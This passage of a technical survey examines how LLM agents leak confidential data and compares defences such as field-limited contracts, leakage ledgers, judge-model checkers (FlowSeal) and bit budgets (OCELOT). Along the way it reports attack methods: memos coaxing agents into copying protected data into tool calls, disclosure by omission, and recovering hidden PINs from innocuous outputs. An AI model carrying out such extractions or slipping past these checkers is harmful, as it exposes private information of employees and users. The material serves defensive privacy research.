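In Xu and colleagues' example, one agent knows when a user is unavailable and why, and a coordinating agent needs a time for a meeting. Deleting words such as "medical" from the schedule may not hide the reason, since the pattern of absences can still reveal it. The contract therefore specifies scheduling as the purpose and the coordinator as the recipient. It allows only two fields: whether a slot is feasible and which slot the agent selected. It expires after one turn and forbids forwarding or saving the data.

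The candidates are the full schedule with reasons, a redacted summary, a feasibility result and a single slot. The software rejects any that contain forbidden fields or too little information, so the coordinator receives a slot or a confirmation. But if a model selects the slot, the contract does not prevent it from choosing one free hour over another for a secret reason.

#### The ledger

The basic version, MNC-C, considers each release on its own. MNC-L also keeps a ledger of how much each release adds to the estimated risk:

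$$\Delta R_t(d) = \max\{0, \; \hat{r}(H_t \oplus d, Z) - \hat{r}(H_t, Z)\},$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the estimated risk of a whole history and $H_t \oplus d$ is the history with $d$ added. Each charge must stay below a threshold, and the total must stay within a budget $B$. This budget limits an estimate, not a number of bits, so a poor estimator can allow a large leak without exceeding it.

If no candidate qualifies, the software can pass the private computation to a trusted broker, which returns only an authorised result or a failure code. Otherwise it declines or asks the user.

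#### Results on paired runs

Xu and colleagues tested these versions on MAGPIE, a benchmark in which agents with private information must coordinate. They ran 200 scenarios on each of three small, older models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B), for 600 paired runs per policy.

Five automated attackers tried to infer the secret, first from the public output alone and then from the public output plus all the internal messages, tool calls, logs and memory. One attacker could also see when the software delegated, failed or ran out of budget. "Excess accuracy" is the largest improvement in accuracy that any attacker gained from seeing the internal records.

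| Policy | Share of tasks completed | Excess accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw sharing | 0.373 | 0.326 |
| Reference monitor alone | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Text-only declassifier | 0.325 | 0.063 |
| Fixed receipts only | 0.528 | 0.035 |
| MNC-C | 0.567 | 0.035 |
| MNC-L | 0.473 | 0.026 |
| MNC-L with delegation | 0.378 | 0.017 |

MNC-C greatly reduced what the internal records revealed. Sending only fixed receipts worked equally well, so the restricted form of the messages probably explains most of the improvement, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

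More surprisingly, agents completed more tasks when they shared less. This may be because small models cope better with short messages, in which case stronger models might not benefit from sharing less.

Excess accuracy excludes whatever the public output reveals. That suits a group of agents whose final output is harmless, but the personnel assistant's main risk is its reply to the employee, so these results are only indirect evidence about that risk.

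#### Controlling later use

In a separate test, Xu and colleagues kept the released text the same and checked whether agents could later misuse it by forwarding, logging or saving it, or by reading it after it had expired. The text-only declassifier allowed 99.9% of the forbidden uses, while MNC-C allowed 0.4% and still let through 99.6% of the legitimate deliveries.

The first figure is unsurprising, because a program that only rewrites text cannot block later use. The reference monitor without MNC is a fairer comparison, and it let through only 0.008. The test therefore shows that a monitor works, but it doesn't show much about whether MNC's contracts improve on an ordinary monitor. Contracts also cannot stop employees from repeating the average once they have read it on a screen.

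#### The budget sweep

Xu and colleagues then varied the ledger's budget, again with 600 runs for each setting:

| Budget $B$ | Share of tasks completed | Excess accuracy | Share of runs in which the system declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.421 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| 0.2 | 0.492 | 0.021 | 0.171 |
| 0.5 | 0.548 | 0.035 | 0.094 |
| 1.0 | 0.567 | 0.048 | 0.052 |
| 2.0 | 0.565 | 0.062 | 0.047 |

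No run exceeded its budget. By Xu and colleagues' selection rule, a budget of 0.5 gave the best balance, but MNC-C had the same excess accuracy without a ledger and completed slightly more tasks. On these figures, the ledger is worth having only at budgets of 0.2 or less, where it reduces task completion by at least 7 percentage points. The sweep is also hard to reconcile with the main comparison, in which MNC-L completed 0.473 of tasks with an excess accuracy of 0.026, a combination that none of the sweep's five settings produced.

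#### When no safe value may exist

Some tasks require evidence that comes from the secret itself, so a bare receipt may be useless. Xu and colleagues built 400 such "entangled" cases:

| Policy | Share of tasks completed | Share of cases exposing forbidden information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw sharing | 0.865 | 0.584 |
| Text-only declassifier | 0.745 | 0.194 |
| MNC-C | 0.684 | 0.042 |
| MNC-L | 0.641 | 0.029 |
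| MNC-L with delegation | 0.804 | 0.016 |

Here sharing less did reduce the number of completed tasks. MNC-C declined 22.8% of cases. Delegation recovered much of the loss by sending 41.6% of cases to the broker. The version with delegation also recognised 95.1% of the cases that had no safe receipt. But the broker reads the secrets and decides what to return, so it is a downgrader that someone has to verify.

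Delegation worked much worse on MAGPIE, where it lowered the share of completed tasks from 0.473 to 0.378. Xu and colleagues counted 293 delegation runs in which agents failed to replan after a release, compared with 102 for MNC-C. Even when the broker returned a valid result, the coordinating agent often could not use it. Delegation also took 41% longer than raw sharing, while MNC-C was faster than raw sharing and used 23% fewer tokens.

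A smaller test of 50 scenarios supports letting code, rather than a model, fill in the permitted values. When a model wrote the messages under MNC-C, it made formatting mistakes and copied values wrongly, so the agents completed only 64% of the tasks. When code assembled the messages from the authorised fields, the agents completed all 50. The automatic check found no internal leaks in either version.

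### Writing the menu

The "minimum" in Minimum-Necessary Communication is relative to the candidates the application supplies. If a developer offers only the full salary table and a copy without names, the software will send the copy without names, even if the average salary would have been enough. Xu and colleagues define the term this way because they don't assume a model can find the least revealing message among all possible texts.

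Writing a good menu also takes work. Jacob and colleagues set aside 52 bug reports for development and needed considerable testing to choose the fields for their bug-fixing agent. They suggest automating this step, but a model that designs the menu must not have access to the secrets, or the menu could leak them.

For the average salary and the meeting slot, the company can write the menu in a few lines that list exactly which disclosures it has authorised. A menu for Dana's performance review is harder to write. The company might allow an overall rating on a five-point scale and a yes or no for whether she met her deadlines. These two fields have ten possible combinations, so they carry at most about 3.3 bits, even if a model fills them in.

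The company has then decided in advance that a missed deadline is not a medical detail, but the assistant can't share anything else in the review. If a project leader asks how Dana handled a difficult client, the assistant has no field for the answer. The company can add one, refuse the question, or let a model that has read the review answer in free text.

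## Judging whether free text discloses more than was authorised

When a project leader asks how Dana handled a difficult client, or someone asks for a summary of a report or a draft reply to a customer, the permitted output is a few sentences written by a model that has read the confidential document. Someone then has to judge whether those sentences reveal more than the company authorised.

### What wording can add

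Prose can add information even when the permitted value is a single number. Suppose the assistant reads the four salaries and replies, "60, pulled up by one high earner." The 60 is the authorised average, and a careful analyst might add the same remark, because an average can mislead when one value is far above the rest. But the lists (40, 50, 60, 90) and (55, 55, 65, 65) both average 60, so the policy requires that the reader be unable to tell them apart, and the remark is true only of the first.

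Word choice can disclose a fact without stating it. Suppose the company permits a summary of Dana's performance review but not the medical reason for an absence. The sentence "Dana missed the March deadline, understandably" contains no medical information, but a model would be unlikely to add "understandably" if the review blamed poor planning. Putting the absence first, spending three sentences on it, or refusing to discuss March could also hint at the reason. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), a model repeated a list but left out the one item that overlapped with its secret, so a reader could tell which item mattered.

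Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, measured how much a secret shapes unrelated writing. They gave each model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. The secret word never appeared in any story, but one story written with the secret "violin" described a slender stringed instrument. A second model then read two stories written with different secrets and picked the one written with a given secret, so guessing would be right half the time. For five of the seven writing models, it was right in 64% to 79% of trials.

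Stricter instructions did not solve the problem. When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid everything associated with the word, the guesser did worse than chance for six of the seven models. For example, a model hiding "patience" wrote about a man who hurls a plate at a wall and speeds off in his car. An attacker who knows about this pattern can reverse the guess.

Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. Essays in a fixed five-paragraph form also revealed little for four of the five models tested on them. A company could therefore reduce leaks by fixing the outline of its summaries, so that the model makes fewer choices that a secret could influence. It could not expect to do as well as with jokes, because a summary has to depend on the document.

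### Working definitions of a leak

To measure leakage, researchers need a rule for deciding whether an answer contains a leak. Bodea and colleagues found that few of the papers they surveyed state explicitly which form of leakage they protect against. Even a system described as "provably" secure may not be protected against leaks in its answers. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) proves that encryption keeps stored documents confidential, but the proof does not cover what an answer reveals to an authorised user.

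#### Copied strings and overlap scores

The simplest rule looks for copied text. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, write $S$ for the sensitive content in the store and $y$ for the answer. Verbatim leakage occurs if

$$\exists s \in S \text{ such that } s \subseteq y,$$

which means that some piece of sensitive content appears in the answer. *AgentSecBench* (2026) uses a rule of this kind in its test of retrieval, where an answer leaks only if it contains a planted string.

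Flagging any output that contains the secret works for passwords but not reliably for salaries. Cem earns 60, so this rule flags the answer "60" even though that answer is authorised. It also misses leaks that reword the secret, as does Evertz and colleagues' planted-string test.

Arzanipour and colleagues also measure an attack's success by whether the answer's similarity to a retrieved document reaches a threshold. One common similarity score, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with that of each text. Suppose the review says "Dana missed the March deadline because of an operation". The permitted summary "Dana missed the March deadline" matches five of the review's nine words and scores 0.71 out of 1. The sentence "She was in hospital that month" shares no words with the review and scores 0. Any threshold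 low enough to block the sentence about hospital would also block the permitted summary.

A secret can also leak through text that has no visible connection to it. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in a model's instructions, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for lists of random even numbers. They threw out every list containing the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit. They then used a copy of the model to calculate how likely it would have been to write the remaining lists if the PIN had been $s$, and looked for the best candidate:

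$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y^{(i)}; s).$$

Here $y^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th list and $\ell$ is its average log-probability per token. With about 20 lists for each PIN, Bhardwaj and colleagues exactly identified 24 of 50 PINs, each drawn from 10,000 possibilities. The attack requires the model's weights, and it worked much less well on two other models, finding one of six PINs on one and none of six on the other. They have not tried it on prose.

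#### Judges and guessers

A judge model reads the secret and the answer and decides whether the answer reveals the secret. It can recognise a paraphrase, but its verdict depends on how its instructions define a leak. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), an answer leaks a secret only if it reveals the core details completely and explicitly, and hints do not count. By that standard, "pulled up by one high earner" would probably not be judged a leak.

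Another approach is to measure how well an attacker can guess the secret from the answer. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, compared the two methods. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection of facts about one user, such as health conditions and financial events, and had it carry out routine writing tasks. They then trained a small model to guess from the text whether a particular fact had been in the context. Their score subtracts the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct detections:

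| Method | Correct detections | False alarms | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained guesser | 0.638 | 0.319 | 0.319 |
| Judge model | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.058 |

Much of the difference comes from the guesser raising more false alarms than the judge. When Fairoze and colleagues held it to the judge's false-alarm rate, it still detected 14.0% of the facts, compared with the judge's 8.2%, including some that the text never discusses.

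They also hid random numbers in the contexts of eight commercial models and asked for harmless output, such as lists of numbers. Using only the text, their best attack recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that a model told to protect a number avoids writing it, and that a trained guesser can detect the omission. On Opus, a long and emphatic secrecy instruction raised the share of digits recovered from 5.4% to 64.3%, where chance is 10%. Responses to open-ended prompts leaked almost nothing about the numbers, so these figures can't be used to estimate how much a summary would leak.

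Guessing accuracy is also a flawed measure, because it counts authorised information as leakage. Anyone given the authorised average of 60 can rule out salaries of 70, 80, 80 and 90. A fair test would discount what a guesser could infer from the average alone, as Backes and Pfitzmann do with their referee.

### The paired-store test

A tester can avoid this problem by keeping the permitted value fixed. The method applies the equivalence-relation model directly:

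1. Build two stores that the policy requires to look alike, such as one with salaries of 40, 50, 60 and 90 and one with 55, 55, 65 and 65.
2. Ask the assistant the same question many times with each store, starting a fresh session each time.
3. Train a guesser on some of the answers to tell which store each came from.
4. Measure its accuracy on the rest.

Let $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ be the probabilities of answer $y$ with the first and second store. If each store is equally likely, the best possible guesser is right with probability

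$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|.$$

The best guesser is right half the time only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the assistant adds "pulled up by one high earner" to a fifth of its answers with the first store and never with the second, with no other difference between its answers. The best guesser is then right 60% of the time. Scoring 60% on 200 new answers would be strong evidence against the claim that the assistant reveals only the average, because someone guessing at random would do that well in only about 0.3% of tests.

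The test has to allow for ordinary variation between answers, because a model's output can differ even when the confidential data is the same. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave agents customer profiles that differed only in income, which was $75,000, $175,000 or $275,000. The policy forbade any use of income in the tool call that the agents had to write. Of 60 pairs with different incomes, 58 produced different calls, but this alone could not show that the agents had used income. Dong and colleagues therefore repeated each income five times under each condition to measure the ordinary variation. Against this baseline, they found no link between income and the fields they had chosen in advance, such as the product tier.

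They also ran a control in which the policy allowed income to determine the tier, to check that their method could detect a real link. Without such a control, a finding of no difference in a paired test might only mean that the guesser is weak. Their result covers only two models and a few fixed fields, and they treated differences in free text only as a diagnostic.

A paired test can refute a claim of security but cannot prove one. If four salaries are each a whole number of thousands from 20 to 200, 708,561 possible lists average exactly 60, which makes about 250 billion pairs. A test covers a few of these pairs, with a few questions and one guesser. A better guesser might succeed where the first one failed, and updating the model could change the result.

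Writing the pairs is useful in itself when the permitted output is prose, because each pair settles a question that a phrase like "without the medical details" leaves open. For Dana's review, the tester could replace the operation with a family wedding, then with a forgotten appointment, and ask each time whether the summary should stay the same. If the project leader may know whether the absence was excusable, the summaries for the operation and the wedding must look alike, but the one for the forgotten appointment may differ.

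But no finite set of pairs covers every review that a manager might write. Fairoze and colleagues face the same difficulty in training. Developers can make a model's output independent of a short number by working through every possible number, but when the secret is in ordinary language, nobody knows the full set of texts that should leave the output unchanged.

### How reliably models judge disclosures

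A paired test needs many answers, so it cannot check a single reply before the assistant sends it. Developers often use a judge model for that. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), the judge agreed with human annotators on 92.0% of 50 tasks and 95.5% of 157 protected facts. The paper attributes this agreement to clear privacy contracts and to the judge's explicit references to the leaked content. In PrivacyBench, the judge matched the human verdict in 93 of 100 conversations under a strict definition of disclosure that excludes hints.

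*CI-Work* (2026), which studies agents in companies, reports 88.0% agreement between its judge and the human consensus. The judge rarely raised false alarms but missed subtle uses of sensitive information in about 10% of cases. In a check before release, a missed leak is worse than a false alarm because it discloses information instead of delaying a reply.

Judges do worse when the question is whether a disclosure fits its context. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Without human examples, leading models disagreed substantially with one another. Their average kappa with carefully checked human labels was 0.45 for leaks and rose to 0.59 when the models could read people's annotations of other responses. A company could do the same by showing its judge earlier decisions, although 0.59 is still far from reliable.

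*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) also raises the possibility that judges may follow habits from their training instead of the instructions for the case. For example, a judge might keep treating a missed deadline as a medical detail even though the company had decided it was not one.

All these studies use human verdicts as the standard, so they cannot count leaks that people overlook. Fairoze and colleagues' trained guesser found some of these leaks, which even a judge that agreed perfectly with people would miss.

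### FlowSeal

Shim, Karim and colleagues built a judge into FlowSeal, a working defence described in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. FlowSeal protects a person's records when others send requests to an agent that can read them.

The team started from the weaknesses of defences that rely on the agent's own model. Dong and colleagues found that when an untrusted memo claimed that protected data was required, agents copied some of the data into a tool call in 40 of 90 sessions, although their instructions restricted its use. One defence that Shim and colleagues tested is an instruction to seek the owner's consent when the model receives a request for information. This instruction has no effect if the model does not recognise a request as one.

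In one attack, an outsider gives the agent a mixture of true and false statements about someone and gets it to remove the false ones. The agent writes nothing confidential, but it confirms the true statements by leaving them in place. A filter that checks only what the agent writes would miss this disclosure.

#### How it works

1. FlowSeal registers each sensitive record with its owner, its category and the people who may receive it. Ownership comes from the source system, such as an email's sender field or a document's access list, so no model has to guess which records are sensitive.
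2. An interceptor outside the model handles every tool call. When the agent reads something, the interceptor records which protected records it contained.
3. When the agent tries to write or share something, the interceptor looks up the recipient. It allows recipients whom the owner trusts and blocks those on a list of untrusted ones.
4. For anyone else, if protected records are involved, it sends the text to a content checker. This is a separate model call that receives only those records and the proposed text. It answers "SAFE" or "BLOCKED" and gives no reason, since an explanation could itself leak something.

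The checker receives none of the attacker's conversation with the agent except what the agent copies into the proposed text. It also receives the full records, so it might detect that a list of surviving statements matches them.

Shim and colleagues express the release rule with labels. Let $\ell(c)$ be the label of the content and $\ell(d)$ the label of the destination, with $\top$ for protected records and $\bot$ for outside destinations. The agent may write $c$ to $d$ only if

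$$\ell(c) \sqsubseteq \ell(d) \quad \text{or} \quad \textit{declassify}(c,d) = \text{SAFE}.$$

By their Theorem 1, no run of the agent can send content derived from a protected record to an outside destination unless the checker wrongly returns "SAFE". This follows because anything the agent writes after reading a protected record has a label above $\bot$, so it can leave only with the checker's approval.

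The theorem therefore guarantees the path that information takes, much as Rushby's policies do, but a language model judges the content, and no limit on its errors has been proven. The theorem also covers only registered records, and in one test FlowSeal released a health detail that nobody had registered.

#### What the tests found

The table compares FlowSeal with the consent rule on three new attacks. The figures are the percentages of sensitive items that leaked.

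| Attack | Consent rule in the prompt | FlowSeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure presented as shared work | 52.2 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure by omission | 75.6 | 2.3 |
| Request and disclosure on separate channels | 43.8 | 2.2 |

FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of items across all eight kinds of attack. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks that required no secrets, compared with 75.9% for the best of five other defences. That defence leaked up to 54.7% of items under the new attacks.

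FlowSeal relied heavily on the checker both to complete harmless tasks and to limit leakage. When Shim and colleagues replaced the checker with a rule that blocked everything, FlowSeal completed none of the harmless tasks, because every recipient was unknown and the owners ignored requests for consent. When they replaced it with a rule that passed everything, leakage in the shared-work attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%.

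These leakage figures come from a judge model, so they have the limits already described, although two other judges gave similar results. Shim and colleagues also ran the omission attack on real Gmail and Notion accounts, where FlowSeal leaked nothing and a competing defence leaked 34.7%. But that test counted only facts that appeared word for word, so it could not detect paraphrases, which is where they say the checker mainly fails.

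The checker is also inconsistent. In one example, the agent made a blocked text vaguer and submitted it for checking, and the verdict was "SAFE". When the agent then tried to post the text, the interceptor's own check blocked it. The second check prevented a leak here, but each time an agent rewrites a blocked text, there is another chance that the checker will make a mistake.

#### What the checker cannot authorise

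FlowSeal's checker may approve a text only if it contains nothing that anyone could derive from a protected record. It therefore tests that no information at all flows from protected records into the text. "The average is 60" is derived from four protected records, so the checker should block it, along with "60, pulled up by one high earner" and "Dana earns 90".

FlowSeal instead permits releases by consent, one record at a time. If the owner approves a record for a recipient, FlowSeal treats that recipient as trusted for that record. As with GAAP's permissions, any approval broad enough to let Ben learn the average would also let the assistant tell him Dana's salary.

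Consent also worked poorly when Shim and colleagues ran a version of the test in which the requests were legitimate and the owners agreed whenever the agent asked. FlowSeal made only 32.7% of the authorised disclosures, while four other defences made between 61.0% and 85.6%. The researchers attribute FlowSeal's lower rate to its agents asking for consent less often.

To enforce the company's policy, the checker would need a third input describing what the assistant may release, and would have to decide whether the text reveals anything beyond that. For the remark about a high earner, it would have to consider other salary lists with the same average and notice that the remark would be false for some of them. A capable model might manage this for four salaries. For a performance review, it would need the same policy that the company found hard to write. None of the agreement figures above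 measure how well a judge can tell whether text reveals more than a policy allows.

### Judgments that can stop a release but not approve it

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) gives model judgments much less power. It describes software for running long-lived agents, in which fixed rules and people decide what an agent may do. An optional classifier, off by default, can examine requests for approval. It can stop the system from granting a permission automatically or send the request to a person, but it can never supply a missing approval, and it cannot issue a final refusal by itself. The system can grant permissions automatically only for a fixed list of low-risk operations, such as reading files and comparing versions.

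If the model overlooks a leak in FlowSeal, its wrong "SAFE" releases the text. Agent libOS still applies its rules and any required human approval, so the same mistake does not authorise anything.

Some destinations may receive sensitive data only if a person approves the exact release. As in APPA, the approval covers one exact text and destination and leaves the labels on the source data unchanged. It also applies only to specific versions of the source documents and expires after one use or a deadline. If someone approves "60" and the assistant then changes it to "60, pulled up by one high earner", the approval no longer applies.

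This gives the company a precise record of each text it has authorised, but not of what the text reveals. Zhang does not claim a general noninterference theorem. The person who approves a reply may overlook the same hints as a judge model. The phrase "pulled up by one high earner" looks harmless to someone checking only for names and salaries. The approver may also not know what the employee has already learned from earlier replies.

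## Limiting what many answers reveal together

Suppose an employee asks for the average salary of the whole team and, the next day, for the average of everyone except Dana. The answers are 60 and 50. Both are averages over several people, so both might pass a policy that allows group averages. But the difference between the two totals is Dana's salary, which her colleagues could also find by pooling their own:

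$$4 \times 60 - 3 \times 50 = 90.$$

A check on a single answer cannot find this leak, because neither answer alone determines Dana's salary. Two possible salary lists look the same to someone with both answers only if both totals match, and then Dana's salary matches too. A policy that permits both averages therefore also permits the release of her salary, even if its author did not realize it.

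Banning averages of smaller groups would not be enough. When HR raises Dana's salary from 90 to 94, the average for her four-person team rises from 60 to 61. The company has authorised the release of this average, but an employee who sees it before and after the raise, and knows that nobody else got one, can multiply the difference by four to get the size of Dana's raise.

Few defences cover more than single answers. In the survey of secure retrieval by Xu and colleagues, 31 of 64 papers on attacks deal with effects across many queries, compared with 2 of 56 papers on defences. The count includes attacks that spread false information. When the target is confidential data, a multi-query attack uses repeated questions to recover as much of the store as possible.

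### Measuring leakage in bits

To limit a whole series of answers, a company has to measure how much each one adds. Min-entropy leakage measures how much easier a secret has become to guess. If $S$ is the secret and $v$ is everything the observer has seen, the leakage is

$$\log_2 \frac{\max_s P(S = s \mid v)}{\max_s P(S = s)}.$$

The denominator is the chance that the observer's best single guess was right beforehand, and the numerator is the chance afterwards.

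Suppose Dana's absence could have any of eight equally likely reasons: an operation, a hospital test, a wedding, a funeral, a holiday, a house move, jury service or a training course. The assistant says the reason is medical, which rules out six of them. The chance of guessing correctly rises fourfold, from 1/8 to 1/2, which is a leak of 2 bits.

The 2 bits leaked in Dana's case are consistent with the rule that a yes or no carries at most 1 bit, because that rule averages the observer's chance of guessing correctly over all possible answers, as Smith does. The answer is "medical" a quarter of the time, which leaves a one-in-two chance of guessing correctly, and "not medical" three quarters of the time, which leaves a one-in-six chance. On average, the observer guesses correctly 1/4 of the time, double the original 1/8, so the average leakage is 1 bit. The average is useful for comparing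 designs, but it can understate the leak in a single case like Dana's.

A budget in bits, like a limit on the number of possible outputs, does not control which facts the assistant releases. Saying that Dana was at a family event would also leak 2 bits, because two possibilities, the wedding and the funeral, would remain, but the company might allow that answer and forbid the medical one.

### How leakage adds up

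If the employee then asks whether Dana is having an operation, the reply raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/2 to 1. This reveals 1 more bit, for a total of 3 bits. The two amounts can be added because the second is measured from what the observer already knew.

Measuring the leak from each answer separately can greatly underestimate what the answers reveal together. Suppose each salary on a four-person team is equally likely to be any whole number of thousands from 20 to 200, independently of the others. If an employee learns only that the team average is 60, the chance of correctly guessing Dana's salary rises from 1 in 181 to about 1 in 54, a leak of 1.7 bits. Learning only that the other three average 50 leaks nothing about Dana's salary. Together, the two answers reveal it exactly, a leak of 7.5 bits, but adding the separate leaks gives only 1.7.

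The same leak occurs if two employees ask one question each and share the answers, or if an agent sends one average to a contractor and the other to a consultant. The company would miss the leak if it kept a separate record for each recipient, so it needs one record for all recipients that might share what they receive.

### Chains of agents

Leakage can also build up when several agents work in sequence. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study a chain of $N$ agents. Agent $i$ has its own secret $S_i$ and passes its output $O_i$ to the next agent. They measure leakage by mutual information, written $I$, which is the average reduction in an observer's uncertainty. If each agent's output reveals at most $b_i$ about that agent's own secret, they prove that the final output satisfies

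$$I(O_N; S_1, \dots, S_N) \leq \sum_{i=1}^{N} 2^{N-i}\, b_i.$$

In a chain of five agents, the first agent's leakage counts sixteen times. Asif and Amiri conclude that longer chains amplify leakage.

An upper bound cannot show this, and theirs is looser than it needs to be. They assume that the secrets are independent and that later agents learn about earlier secrets only through the messages they receive. Under these assumptions, the last output reveals at most $b_N$ about the last agent's secret, plus at most what the previous output revealed about the earlier secrets:

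$$I(O_N; S_1, \dots, S_N) \leq b_N + I(O_{N-1}; S_1, \dots, S_{N-1}).$$

Repeating this step down the chain gives the plain sum $b_1 + \dots + b_N$, with no doubling.

Their experiments do not show amplification at the final output either. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on medical questions, estimated leakage rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. These figures average what each agent's output reveals about its own secret, and do not measure what the final output reveals about all the secrets. Their training method, which penalises leakage, worked better than the theory. It reduced estimated leakage to 0.06 with two agents and 0.14 with five, while the share of harmless questions answered correctly fell by six percentage points in both cases.

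Even the plain sum would not protect the personnel records, because agents that all read the same salary file do not have independent secrets, and an employee who collects two averages sees more than one output.

### OCELOT

Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, describe software that keeps a running account of what an agent discloses. In their main example, an agent searches for a flight, sends the passenger's name and date of birth to the airline, and pays with a saved card. OCELOT intercepts each outgoing message and processes it as follows:

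1. A small language model, called the defender, marks each piece of text that touches a secret and labels it with the type of secret and whether the recipient needs it. It then proposes to send the piece unchanged, make it coarser, replace it with a standard phrase, black it out or remove it.
2. A verifier, which is ordinary deterministic code, checks the proposal against signed rules for that kind of task. It adds any sensitive fields that the tool's description lists but the defender missed. It treats unlabelled pieces as top risk, and normally allows them only to be blacked out or removed.
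3. The verifier looks up what each piece costs in bits. If a piece could belong to several types of secret, it charges for the most expensive.
4. If the total stays within the budget for the task, the verifier releases the message and records the cost in a ledger. Otherwise it tries coarser versions. If none fits, it refuses or asks the user.

The charge for a message to recipient $z$ is

$$\text{cost} = \mu(z) \sum_i \max_f C(o_i, f),$$

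where $C(o_i, f)$ is the cost of applying change $o_i$ to a secret of type $f$. The multiplier $\mu(z)$ is 1 for a service that the task requires, 2 for a partly trusted recipient and 4 for a possible attacker. It reflects the operator's caution rather than any difference in information, since a date of birth tells an attacker no more than it tells an airline.

Xie and Li estimated leakage by experiment. For each type of secret and each change, two language models tried to guess the secret from hundreds of sample messages, taking earlier releases into account. Their estimate is a 95% upper confidence bound on the better model's gain.

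#### The budget and the privacy claim

One of OCELOT's guarantees is that the recorded costs never exceed the budget $B$:

$$\sum_i \text{cost}_i \leq B.$$

This guarantee follows by arithmetic because the verifier refuses any release that would violate it. It holds even if an attacker controls the defender, as long as the verifier and the software around it work correctly. The guarantee would also hold if every cost in the table were zero, so it does not establish privacy by itself.

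Xie and Li claim that the min-entropy leakage over the whole run is at most $B$. This holds only if the charge for each release is at least as large as what a real observer can infer, which they say they have not proved. Instead, they tested the charges against two stronger models, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The charge covered the measured leak in 92.1% of releases, short of the 95% target. Adding a safety margin and a separate statistical check raised this to 95.3%.

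The shortfalls were concentrated in payment details, full dates of birth and diagnoses made less specific. The assistant releases a less specific diagnosis when it says that Dana's absence is a medical matter. A colleague who saw Dana limping last week might also infer more from that answer than the models did, because the models had no such private knowledge.

The size of the budget matters as much as the accuracy of the costs. Xie and Li compare systems using a limit of 4 bits, which lets the chance of a correct guess rise sixteenfold. That is enough to reveal which of eight reasons explains Dana's absence. In their flight example, the name and date of birth together cost 2.6 bits, but these are placeholder figures. If every birth date over 80 years were equally likely, the date alone would cost 14.8 bits.

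#### Test results

Xie and Li tested OCELOT on five benchmarks: 500 simulated tasks of their own, AgentDojo, AgentDAM-Bench, AgentLeak-2026 (which involves several agents) and ConfAIde (which mostly tests single disclosures). They ran each benchmark five times, for 22,585 runs in total, and OCELOT never exceeded the budget.

The table compares OCELOT with CaMeL, the closest competitor on privacy. Leakage is in bits and excludes data sent to services the task required, such as the airline.

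| Benchmark | OCELOT leakage | OCELOT tasks completed | CaMeL leakage | CaMeL tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own tasks | 0.31 | 91.3% | 0.52 | 62.3% |
| AgentDojo | 0.44 | 88.7% | 0.71 | 51.7% |
| AgentDAM-Bench | 0.38 | 90.4% | 0.61 | 59.8% |
| AgentLeak-2026 | 0.49 | 89.1% | 0.83 | 48.6% |
| ConfAIde | 0.27 | 92.6% | 0.43 | 67.4% |

CaMeL also stayed within 4 bits, but did so by blocking many releases outright. Four other defences exceeded the limit in 16.4% to 52.6% of runs.

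The 22,585 runs evidently compared measured leakage, rather than the ledger's recorded totals, with the limit. When Xie and Li removed the rule that treats unlabelled text as top risk, 14.3% of runs exceeded the limit. The recorded totals could not have exceeded it, because the verifier cannot approve a release that goes over budget. The result is therefore more informative about privacy than a test of the ledger, which would only check for software bugs, but it holds only against the models that did the guessing.

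Xie and Li also tested which parts of OCELOT mattered. On their own tasks, an existing leakage estimator combined with a ledger leaked 1.42 bits and completed 78.4% of tasks. OCELOT with fixed rules instead of the trained defender leaked 1.07 bits and completed 81.9%. The full system leaked 0.31 bits and completed 91.3%. They credit most of the improvement to the coarser versions of messages, but on these figures the trained defender contributed more.

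The ledger was most useful in long tasks. Over runs of up to 50 steps, OCELOT's leakage levelled off near 1 bit, while three of the other defences passed 4 bits between steps 18 and 24. Recipients could still learn more by pooling their data. The guessing models named the secret in 1.2% of runs with one recipient, 6.8% with four and 11.9% with eight.

On 200 human-written tasks with realistic personal data, OCELOT leaked 0.61 bits and completed 85.4% of the tasks. It made runs 18.3% longer and used 1.4 times as many tokens.

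#### What the personnel assistant would need

OCELOT protects users from third parties, so it logs what the agent tells its own user but does not count it against the budget. In the company, the user is the employee who must not learn Dana's salary, so the agent's replies would have to count. Each budget also covers only one task. An employee could get one average today and the other tomorrow, under separate budgets.

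OCELOT's eight types of secret include names, diagnoses and account numbers, but no aggregates, so its table doesn't list how much of the budget an average uses. Someone would have to add that amount, and make it depend, for the second average, on which average the employee already had. Until then, the budget would limit an estimate that misses what the two averages reveal together. The ledger in Minimum-Necessary Communication has the same weakness.

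### Differential privacy for retrieval

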